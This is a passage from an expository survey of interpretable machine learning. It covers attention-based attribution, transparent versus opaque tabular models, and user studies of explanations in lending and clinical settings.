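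Cohen-Wang and colleagues also improved models' answers to questions that require facts from two of several passages by removing the passages with low AT2 scores.

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied much the same method to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions and learned how much each head's attention to a region predicts the effect of hiding it. Across four models, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.40 with averaged attention and 0.70 to 0.72 with learned coefficients. Random scores reached about 0.30, so averaged attention was only slightly better than chance.

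Both sets of scores in that comparison come from the same attention weights, so the weights contain usable evidence of what a model relied on. Averaging them hides most of that evidence, and finding out which heads to use requires intervening on the model. This makes AT2 a post hoc method, because nobody could read its coefficients from the attention weights alone.

AT2 is meant to predict the effects of removing sentences, but like the additive attributions discussed earlier, it can't do so correctly when two sentences each give the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that attention contributes to the probabilities of all the words a model might write next. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, so AT2 may give a high score to evidence for the word the model didn't write.

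Removal is also both the training target and the test, which favours methods of this kind. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds that the two usual scores tend to favour removal-based methods, and that the rankings depend on the model's prior knowledge. If a model has already learned a fact in training, removing the sentence that states it may change little. The attribution scores didn't show whether a passage had supplied new information or had only prompted the model to use what it already knew.

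### Training on the reasons people mark

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) presents ExpNet, a small network that learns to pick out the words people consider important. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. Twelve measure how much the [CLS] token, which BERT uses for classification, attends to that token, and the other twelve measure how much that token attends to [CLS]. ExpNet uses these weights to estimate the probability that a person would mark the word as important.

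Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. The tasks were detecting hate speech, judging film reviews and spotting ungrammatical sentences. People marked the words in all the test examples, but a language model marked the training examples for the film review and grammar tasks. ExpNet's F1 against people's marks was between 0.40 and 0.47, depending on the task, while the best of 13 other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.40.

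These results measure plausibility. BERT is already trained, and neither ExpNet's training nor its testing checks whether BERT's output changes when the highlighted words are removed. If BERT classed a post as hateful because of a username that often appears in hateful posts, ExpNet would lose points for highlighting that username, because a person would mark the insult instead.

Mihaila chose this standard openly, arguing that removal tests rely on unnatural texts and that agreement with people matters more in high-stakes settings. The first point is fair, but it doesn't support the second. A doctor or judge who wants to catch a model's mistakes needs to see the username. ExpNet trained only on cases that BERT had classified correctly, and it may be least reliable when BERT is right or wrong for a reason no person would give.

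### Whether the method fits the model

An attention-based explanation may work well for one network but not another. Jia and colleagues tested this on maps of semiconductor wafers, which a classifier sorts by their pattern of defects. They removed pixels in order of importance, as ranked by each explanation, and averaged the classifier's confidence over the removals. A lower average is better, because confidence should fall quickly once the important pixels are gone.

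Jia and colleagues found that rollout scored 0.211 on a standard image transformer, while Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to find influential regions, scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three other networks. One of the three was also a transformer, but rollout doesn't apply to it because it processes an image in small windows and has no single position that collects information from the whole picture. Jia and colleagues conclude that the explanation should match how a network gathers its evidence, not just whether it uses attention.

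The standard transformer was also the least accurate of the four networks, which could have affected its score, but a control experiment makes this less likely. RISE, a black-box method that tests the model on thousands of randomly masked images, scored about 0.1 on every network, so the large gap came mostly from the explanation methods.

The same control shows that rollout was far from the best available explanation, even for the network that suited it. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of blanking them, the ranking of the networks reversed. They therefore treat faithfulness as a property of the model, the explanation method and the type of removal together.

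Some newer language models don't produce all the weights that these methods need. *Jevidence*, a 2026 study of evidence for model decisions, used AT2 as a comparison on Qwen models that include linear-attention layers. Those layers have no attention weights to read or block, so a hidden token can still influence the output through them. *Jevidence* therefore fitted AT2 only to the layers with ordinary attention.

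Researchers can also avoid attention weights by passing the output score backwards through the network and dividing it among the inputs at each step. In Kang and colleagues' tests, one such method was about as accurate as the learned coefficients but took roughly 100 times as long. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method's rules can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. That is a serious fault if the attributions are supposed to predict the effects of removing inputs, which would be identical in both networks.

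### Language models built for attribution

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to support explanations from the start, rather than repairing them after training. They consider an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance, and the intervention is of a kind used in the model's training.

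Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in randomly masked tokens. The masked fine-tuning described earlier addresses unfamiliar inputs in the same way, but Steerling-8B uses masking throughout its main training.

A second change makes part of the model readable. Just before the output, Steerling-8B expresses its internal vector in terms of concepts with plain descriptions, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". The score for a possible word y is then an exact sum:

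score of y = sum of the concepts' contributions to y + remainder

If three concepts contribute 2.0, 0.9 and −0.3 and the remainder is 0.4, the score is 3.0. Switching off the second concept lowers it to exactly 2.1. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

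The concept sum has the same kind of limit as RETAIN, the model of patient visits described earlier. The contributions add up exactly, but an ordinary transformer calculates how active each concept is, and the sum doesn't explain that calculation. The concept descriptions may also be incomplete. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its contribution would still be numerically correct, but the label would mislead a reader about what had influenced the output. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee covers particular questions about an output and does not make every part of the model understandable.

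Steerling-8B scores each input token by how much the output changes when that token alone is masked, so it can miss redundant evidence, as leave-one-out can.

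## What transparency costs in accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects as a myth the common assumption that a model people can read must be less accurate than a complex one. She helped develop the CORELS and GOSDT algorithms, so she has a stake in the question, but much of the later debate starts from her paper.

### Rudin's argument

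Rudin first claims that post hoc explanations, by which she means surrogates, must sometimes be wrong. If a surrogate matched the complex model on every input, we could use it instead. So if we still need the complex model, the surrogate must differ from it somewhere. Even where the two agree, they may use different features, as the lender's model and the savings surrogate did.

This claim holds for surrogates of a whole model, but not for every post hoc explanation. "Ana's debt guarantees her refusal" is exactly true of the lender's policy, although it gives no information about Ben and could not replace the policy. Software can find such sufficient reasons for some black boxes too. Rudin also objects that a correct explanation may leave out too much. In her example, a heatmap shows which parts of a photograph a network used as evidence for the label "Siberian husky". The heatmap for "transverse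 flute" looks almost the same, so neither explains why the network chose one label over the other.

She then argues that the complex model is usually unnecessary. When the data are structured and the features have clear meanings, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or rule lists. She once worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models to find and fix problems in the data. She also reports that transparent models did just as well in a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations.

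A short model also leaves less room for mistakes when people use it. Rudin describes a risk score with more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use transparent models. She suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. This rule doesn't cover cases where the transparent model is slightly less accurate, so the size of the gap matters. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. They may not currently know this, because most people who use machine learning never try to build a transparent model, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019).

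### Why a good simple model may exist

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate transparent models in many fields. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. (The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.) For the lender's 100 past decisions, the full tree makes no mistakes, a tree that tests only debt makes 4 and a tree that tests only savings makes 5. With ε = 0.05, all three belong to the set. With ε = 0.03, only the full tree does.

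The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Suppose 10,000 rule lists are short enough to read, and each has an independent chance of being in the set. If that chance is one in 100,000, the set has only about a 10% chance of containing any of them. If it is one in 1,000, the set almost certainly contains at least one. Real rule lists are not independent draws, so these numbers are only an illustration.

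Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a simple model is among the good ones. The 528 near-optimal trees that Babbar and colleagues found for home-equity loans don't prove it either, because they were all small, and the best small tree might still be less accurate than the best complex model.

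The set also depends on how much data we have. If a model is right about 90% of the time, a test on 100 cases measures its accuracy with a standard error of 3 percentage points, so we can't distinguish it from a model that is 2 points worse. With 100,000 cases the standard error is about 0.1 points, and we can easily detect the difference. The set also depends on the best model available. Rudin suggests boosted trees as the standard, but if someone invents a more accurate kind of model, some simple models may drop out of the set.

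### Images, text, cost and secrecy

Rudin's claim about equal accuracy is limited to structured data, and she accepts that deep learning performs much better on images. A short rule about individual pixels would be useless, so she proposes designing a form of transparency that suits the field. Her example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head. It adds up the weighted similarities for each species and picks the highest total. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. As with Steerling-8B's concepts, the sum is exact but doesn't explain how the network calculated each similarity.

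The 2019 attention experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy a more transparent model loses on text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler classifier, which processed each word separately, scored about 0.01 lower in F1 than a recurrent network on film reviews and about 0.08 lower on the diabetes task. Rules and trees probably lose more accuracy on most texts, because a tree with six levels can check for at most six words in any one review.

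Transparent models also take more work to build. Finding the best short model is computationally harder than fitting an unconstrained one, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. Rudin argues that in high-stakes settings this effort costs less than a flawed model would. That seems right for a large bank or hospital system, but she admits that many organisations lack analysts with the necessary training.

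Language models might reduce the work. Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, had one language model write classification rules in plain English and another apply them, with revisions after each round. On five of six small datasets, the majority vote of three such rule sets was more accurate than seven baselines, including CORELS, decision trees and EBMs. However, a baseline that always guessed the most common class scored only 31.5% on two of the datasets, which is strange for a choice between two classes and suggests either very small test sets or a mistake in the figures. A language model also may not apply a rule as written, and Baker rejected one model because it couldn't follow the instructions.

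Rudin considers secrecy the hardest obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could read the model and apply it themselves. She thinks only policy can solve this, and suggests paying developers a lump sum to release their models to the public.

Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a well-designed model should be hard to game, because improving your credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. This holds for Ana's debt, which she can reduce only by repaying it or earning more, but it holds less well for features that are only correlated with being a good borrower. If the lender used savings and published the threshold, an applicant could meet it by borrowing a month's income from a relative and returning it the next day.

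### Transparent methods compared with each other

Billa and colleagues tested twelve transparent methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for predicting a number (regression) and 79 for choosing between two classes (classification). They report sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, because they count the four used for both tasks twice. Besides linear models, naive Bayes, greedy trees, GOSDT and EBMs, they included nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. They tuned each method separately for each dataset and limited greedy trees to six levels to keep them readable.

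In regression, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, polynomial regression and a neural network that adds up one curve per feature formed a second group. Trees, nearest neighbours and the plain linear models came last. But in a direct comparison of scores, the difference between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. The methods also performed similarly when a single feature was closely related to the outcome.

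In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them reliably. Billa and colleagues then tried to use properties of the dataset, such as its size and how much the classes overlapped, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for regression but failed for classification, so they advise testing several methods for a yes/no decision like the lender's. Choosing a tree over another transparent model may reduce accuracy only slightly, but nobody can know this in advance.

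The study also tested models on cases that differ from the training data. For regression, it trained them without one quarter of the range of outcomes and tested them on that quarter. EBMs and symbolic regression still ranked near the top, while trees and polynomial regression fell in the rankings.

GOSDT's optimal trees were much smaller than greedy trees and only slightly less accurate, but they took about 100 times as long to train. The extra time matters little to a lender that trains a new model once a year, but it could be a problem for a system that needs frequent retraining.

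The study includes no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model. Billa and colleagues count the nodes in a tree or the terms in a linear model rather than measuring whether people understand the models, and they don't try to compare the readability of a tree with that of an EBM. The study also leaves out rule lists.

### Transparent models compared with the most accurate ones

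A public leaderboard provides part of the missing comparison. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks on tables. They rate models by Elo, the system that chess players use, in which a model gains points by beating others on a dataset. If models A and B have ratings of a and b, then

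expected share of wins for A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 400 points means A should win about 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings of 99 entries as of the end of October 2026. Each of the last four models in the table is rated as a combination of several tuned versions.

| Model | Kind | All 51 datasets | 13 regression datasets | 38 classification datasets |
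|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1957 | 2395 | 1920 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1859 | 2144 | 1845 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1411 | 1515 | 1416 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1400 | 1521 | 1400 |
| EBM | Transparent | 1254 | 1150 | 1302 |
| Linear model | Transparent | 988 | 435 | 1070 |

According to these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM about 70% of the time overall, with 64% in classification and 89% in regression, though the regression figure comes from only 13 datasets. Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM about 98% of the time. A combination of EBMs is also harder to read than a single EBM, and the best single configuration is rated only 1220.

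EBMs trail opaque models furthest in regression. Billa and colleagues ranked EBMs first in regression, but only among transparent models, and linear models do far worse there than EBMs do.

Elo reflects how often a model wins, but not by how much. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also reports "improvability", which is how much a user would gain by switching from a given model to the best one for each dataset. On the October leaderboard, this was 20.6% for the EBM, 16.7% for CatBoost and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular.

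The absolute difference in score between transparent and opaque models can be negligible on a single dataset. On a large health survey, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score about 88,000 people, and TabICL took 19 minutes.

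The gap is clearer in averages over many datasets. Biloš and colleagues compared TabPFN with XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, on 49 classification datasets. TabPFN's average score was 0.854 and XGBoost's was 0.828, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. EBMs are usually less accurate than boosted trees, so they probably trail foundation models by somewhat more. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, 2 percentage points would mean 200 more correct predictions.

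In 2025, Erickson and colleagues still found boosted trees to be strong contenders and foundation models to be best mainly on small datasets, but by October 2026 foundation models held the top ten places in the ranking. In credit, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. There are exceptions. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) shows XGBoost beating TabPFN-3 on two large intensive-care databases, by 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other.

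Foundation models also have a smaller lead when the test is more realistic. TabArena splits its data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, also includes tests on later periods or on new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data. The ratings that Cheng and colleagues give imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat CatBoost on BeyondArena about 86% of the time in regression and 80% in classification, compared with 99% and 95% on TabArena. The BeyondArena ratings include no EBM, so they don't show how much accuracy a transparent model would lose under these conditions.

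Rudin's claim therefore fits the models of 2018 better than those of 2026. In classification, an EBM is often close to boosted trees and sometimes ties with every other model. But on average, the best foundation models now beat every transparent model on the leaderboard, so a general claim that transparency doesn't reduce accuracy is out of date. This makes her weaker proposal more useful, since an organisation can find out how much accuracy it would lose on its own data only by building both kinds of model.

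Some researchers are trying to build explanations into foundation models. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents a model that learns to produce Shapley values along with its predictions. It was competitive with a random forest (0.851) but less accurate than TabPFN v2 (0.872). Its users would still have to deal with the disputes over what Shapley values mean.

Many tables also contain text, such as addresses or notes. Boosted trees can use these columns only after software has turned the words into numbers. Prior Labs reports that, on a benchmark of 108 tables with text, its strongest model won 98% of comparisons with the best model that wasn't a foundation model.

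The next table compares the families, using overall TabArena leaderboard ratings where available. The leaderboard does not include single trees or rule lists.

| Family | Accuracy on tables | Accuracy on text | Exact in the explanation | Approximate or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule lists and rule sets | Sometimes close to complex models in classification | Probably low unless a few words settle the answer | The rule that fired | Whether that rule is a sufficient reason, and whether there are others |
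| Single decision trees | Similar to most transparent models in classification, weaker in regression | Probably low unless a few words settle the answer | The path | Which conditions on the path made a difference, unless software removes the redundant ones |
| EBMs | 1254 | Probably limited, because they combine at most two words at a time | Each curve's contribution to the score | What the curves say about the world when features are correlated |
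| Boosted trees | About 1400 | Usable on text columns, but behind foundation models | Every split, though there are too many to read | The importance of each feature, which depends on the attribution method |
| Attention networks for text | Not designed for tables | F1 of about 0.90 on film reviews in 2019 | The weight on each vector | Which words supplied the information in that vector |
| Tabular foundation models | 1859 to 1957 for the two listed above | Best results on tables with text columns | The attention weights on rows or columns | Which features decided the case |

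## Whether people can use the explanations

Leaderboards score a model's output alone, but a loan officer or doctor often reads that output and then makes the decision. A loan officer who can follow an explanation can predict what the model will do with the next applicant. If she trusts the model, she accepts its answers more readily, but her decisions improve only if she accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. Few experiments measure how well people predict the model, how much they trust it and whether their decisions improve, all in the same study.

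### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared how quickly, correctly and confidently people could use these formats. A decision table gives each combination of conditions its own row. The loan policy needs four:

| Late payments | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Above 40% | Refuse |
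| Three or more | 40% or less | Refuse |
| Fewer than three | Above 40% | Refuse |
| Fewer than three | 40% or less | Accept |

The first row describes Ben's current situation, and he can see from the next two that fixing only one of his problems won't get him the loan. The rule that fired for him in the loan list mentions only his late payments.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study in which people preferred decision tables for a credit-scoring task and were more accurate with them. It also cites an older study in which people playing games preferred trees to tables. Each extra yes/no condition doubles the number of rows in a table, so a policy with ten conditions could need 1,024 rows.

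Ordered rules seem to be harder to use than unordered ones. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey, sent to 70 students, that asked them to make predictions with five kinds of rule model. Respondents were least accurate with the only ordered list, perhaps because of its chain of "else if" conditions, though differences in model size may also have contributed. Lage and colleagues cite another study in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists. However, unordered rules can contradict each other.

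Decision trees and decision lists are probably both easier for people to use than a neural network. In a small experiment in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people rated a tree and a decision list as easier to use than a simplified network, and worked faster with them. When they later saw the full network, they consistently said they would have given up.

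Lage and colleagues also tested what makes a rule set hard to read. They recruited 900 people online and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would change the result. The table gives the average extra time for a correct answer, with a range where the food and medical versions differed.

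| Addition to the rule set | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1 to 2 seconds, possibly by chance |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "debt above 40% or three late payments". People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules used a name for the combination, such as "risky", than when the rules spelled it out each time, although the name made the lines shorter. This matters for algorithms such as CORELS and GOSDT, which penalise the number of rules or leaves but not how difficult the ideas in them are.

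None of these additions clearly affected accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice questions and told the rest to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would mostly have shown up as extra time. People made more mistakes when they had to judge the effect of a change than when they had to work out a recommendation, and they found these questions harder. Ana has to judge the effect of a change if she wants to know whether paying off some debt would get her the loan.

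### A clear model and its mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied, with either two features or eight and a formula that was either visible or hidden.

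In the first experiment, 1,250 people were divided among these four versions and a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the predictions most accurately. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Doing so would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

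The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Most people would find that absurd, and all participants could see how many rooms the apartment had. Yet those who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

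Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information. Someone busy multiplying bathrooms and square feet by dollar amounts may not notice how unusual the apartment is. The guessing step may have made matters worse, because someone who has just calculated an inflated price may stay close to it. People who couldn't see the formula tended to guess lower, since they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

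The other two experiments partly support this account. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and those who then saw the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes. The fourth, with 800 people, had no guessing step, but the formula still made people worse at correcting mistakes. This effect disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

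The warning also told people what to look for, which would have helped whatever the reason for their oversight, so it isn't a clean test of overload. The first two experiments provide better evidence of overload, because people who saw the eight-feature formula, and so had the most numbers to read, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices. All four experiments used a linear formula, so a three-line rule list might not cause the same problem.

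The clear formula did help the researchers find mistakes. They designed the strange apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much each bathroom raised the predicted price. An auditor with a day to study a lender's model is in a similar position to the researchers, while a loan officer with a queue of applicants is more like the participants.

### Heatmaps and their readers

The tests of attention described earlier mostly measure whether a heatmap highlights what the model used. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether heatmaps that do so also help people. They chose a network that identifies birds in photographs because earlier studies had found that heatmaps for images agree with measures of feature importance.

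They randomly assigned 180 students to nine groups. Five groups saw heatmaps, each made by a different method, and one saw no explanations. The other three saw explanations that went beyond shading. One kind named concepts that mattered, such as stripes for a zebra. Another was counterfactual, which means that it showed a change to the picture that would have changed the answer. After a learning phase, the students predicted which new photographs the network would get right. Akula and Zhu scored

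positive trust = share of the network's correct answers that the student expected to be correct

negative trust = share of its wrong answers that the student expected to be wrong

and combined the two into a score for reliance. A student with blind faith in the network would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so these scores measure whether trust is justified.

Students who saw concepts or counterfactuals did significantly better than students who saw no explanation, but students who saw heatmaps did not. Students rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from heatmaps.

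Akula and Zhu conclude that attention can't be used as an explanation, which goes further than their evidence. Their heatmaps came from post hoc methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM, and the network had no attention layer, so they did not test attention weights. They also relied on other studies to claim that the maps were faithful. The experiment still adds something removal tests can't. A heatmap may correctly shade a bird's head without showing whether the network used the colour, the beak or something else there, so a reader can't predict what the network will do with the next bird.

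Readers can also approve of a heatmap that is not faithful, as they did when Zhong, Shao and McKeown trained attention on words that people had marked. In about 700 judgements of heatmaps for sentences about opinions, people called them sensible 88% of the time without this training and 93% with it.

### Trust and better decisions

More trust can improve decisions or make them worse, depending on how accurate the model is. Suppose a loan officer wrongly overrides one in ten of a model's correct answers and fixes four in ten of its mistakes. If the model is right about 90 of 100 applicants, she gets 90 − 9 + 4 = 85 right. An explanation that persuaded her to accept every answer would raise this to 90. If the model is right about only 60 applicants, she gets 60 − 6 + 16 = 70 right, and the same explanation would lower this to 60.

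Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested how several kinds of explanation affect loan decisions. Their 288 participants, most of whom had little experience with loans, each accepted or refused eight applications. One group worked without a model, and another saw only the model's answer, its confidence and its stated accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation, which was similar past cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. The model was right about roughly 63% of the applications, although participants were told it was 83% accurate.

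In Cau and Spano's main analysis, no kind of explanation significantly improved participants' accuracy. High model confidence had a clearer effect, more than tripling the odds that a participant followed the model. In a follow-up analysis, counterfactuals improved accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand than feature attributions. That result needs repeating because it came from one of many unplanned comparisons. If it holds, choosing the explanation that people find easiest to understand would be a mistake.

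Studies of professionals often rely on such ratings. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians attributions, counterfactuals and rules for a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. The clinicians rated how much they agreed that each explanation increased their trust in the model, on a scale from −2 to 2. The averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also came first for understanding, and led clinicians to make the most changes to their rankings of the five most important signs of risk.

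The comparison somewhat favoured attributions, because they showed five to seven features per patient, while the other explanations averaged fewer than four. The rules were also post hoc, so the result provides little evidence about rule-based models. More importantly, Brown and colleagues didn't measure whether the clinicians made better decisions. All five patients were at high risk and the model had flagged them all, so the clinicians never had to recognise a false alarm.

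Doctors may like an explanation because it agrees with what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a set of interviews with heart specialists and other staff, one clinician praised a SHAP plot because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a field study of hospital rosters, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations. Those who looked more often were more satisfied, but the study did not check whether they had read the plots correctly.

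The same gap between approval and performance appears in medical imaging. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other attributions tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts improved both opinions and decisions, which fits Akula and Zhu's results with students. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile.

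*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which found that explanations did help. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice written by the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong. It gives a range where the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

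| Advice | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Model's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points, possibly by chance | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order | 2.5 points, possibly by chance | 65% for the first | 63% to 80% for the first |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

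Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Better advice may explain part of this difference, since the model was right about 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for this, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

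They suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or none. The reasoning may instead have made them more willing to accept correct advice. This would help when the model is right 80% of the time, but would help less, or not at all, with a weaker model. The benefit also doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful, since a language model can describe steps it did not use, as in the addition example.

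Some evidence suggests that explanations can help clinicians tell good advice from bad. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones than clinicians who saw none. But the review also lists this experiment among three in which clinicians sometimes relied on the system too much or in a biased way. This risk grew when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

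## Clinical prediction and diagnosis

Hospitals use models for several kinds of decision, and what makes an explanation useful depends on who reads it. A doctor who uses a risk score to choose a drug or a test needs to see which facts produced the score, so that she can check them against the patient and notice what the score leaves out. A ward nurse warned that a patient is deteriorating needs to know within seconds what to check.

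Hospital coders turn notes into standard codes for diagnoses, as in the diabetes task that Jain and Wallace used to test attention. A highlighted sentence helps a coder if it shows that the patient has diabetes, even if the model relied on a drug name elsewhere in the note. A doctor reading a summary wants a link from each statement to the note that supports it. These readers can check the output, so an unfaithful explanation does limited harm.

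A prediction from years of patient records is harder to check, because the doctor has no time to read them all and the outcome hasn't happened yet. If the explanation attributes the prediction to the wrong visit, she probably won't find out. The people who approve a model also need to find mistakes that could affect many patients.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known mistake of this kind. It came from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home.

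The project compared models by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The researchers also trained a rule-based model, which was less accurate but readable. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, when the team asked about this rule, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model might have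 sent patients with asthma home without this care.

The neural network had surely learned the same asthma pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received intensive treatment, the network might have learned to classify them as safe to send home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could change.

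Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive tree model, an early form of the explainable boosting machine, to data from the project. The data covered 14,199 patients, and the model had one plot for each of the 46 features and 10 maps for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than that of boosted trees (0.849), a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The asthma plot again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma.

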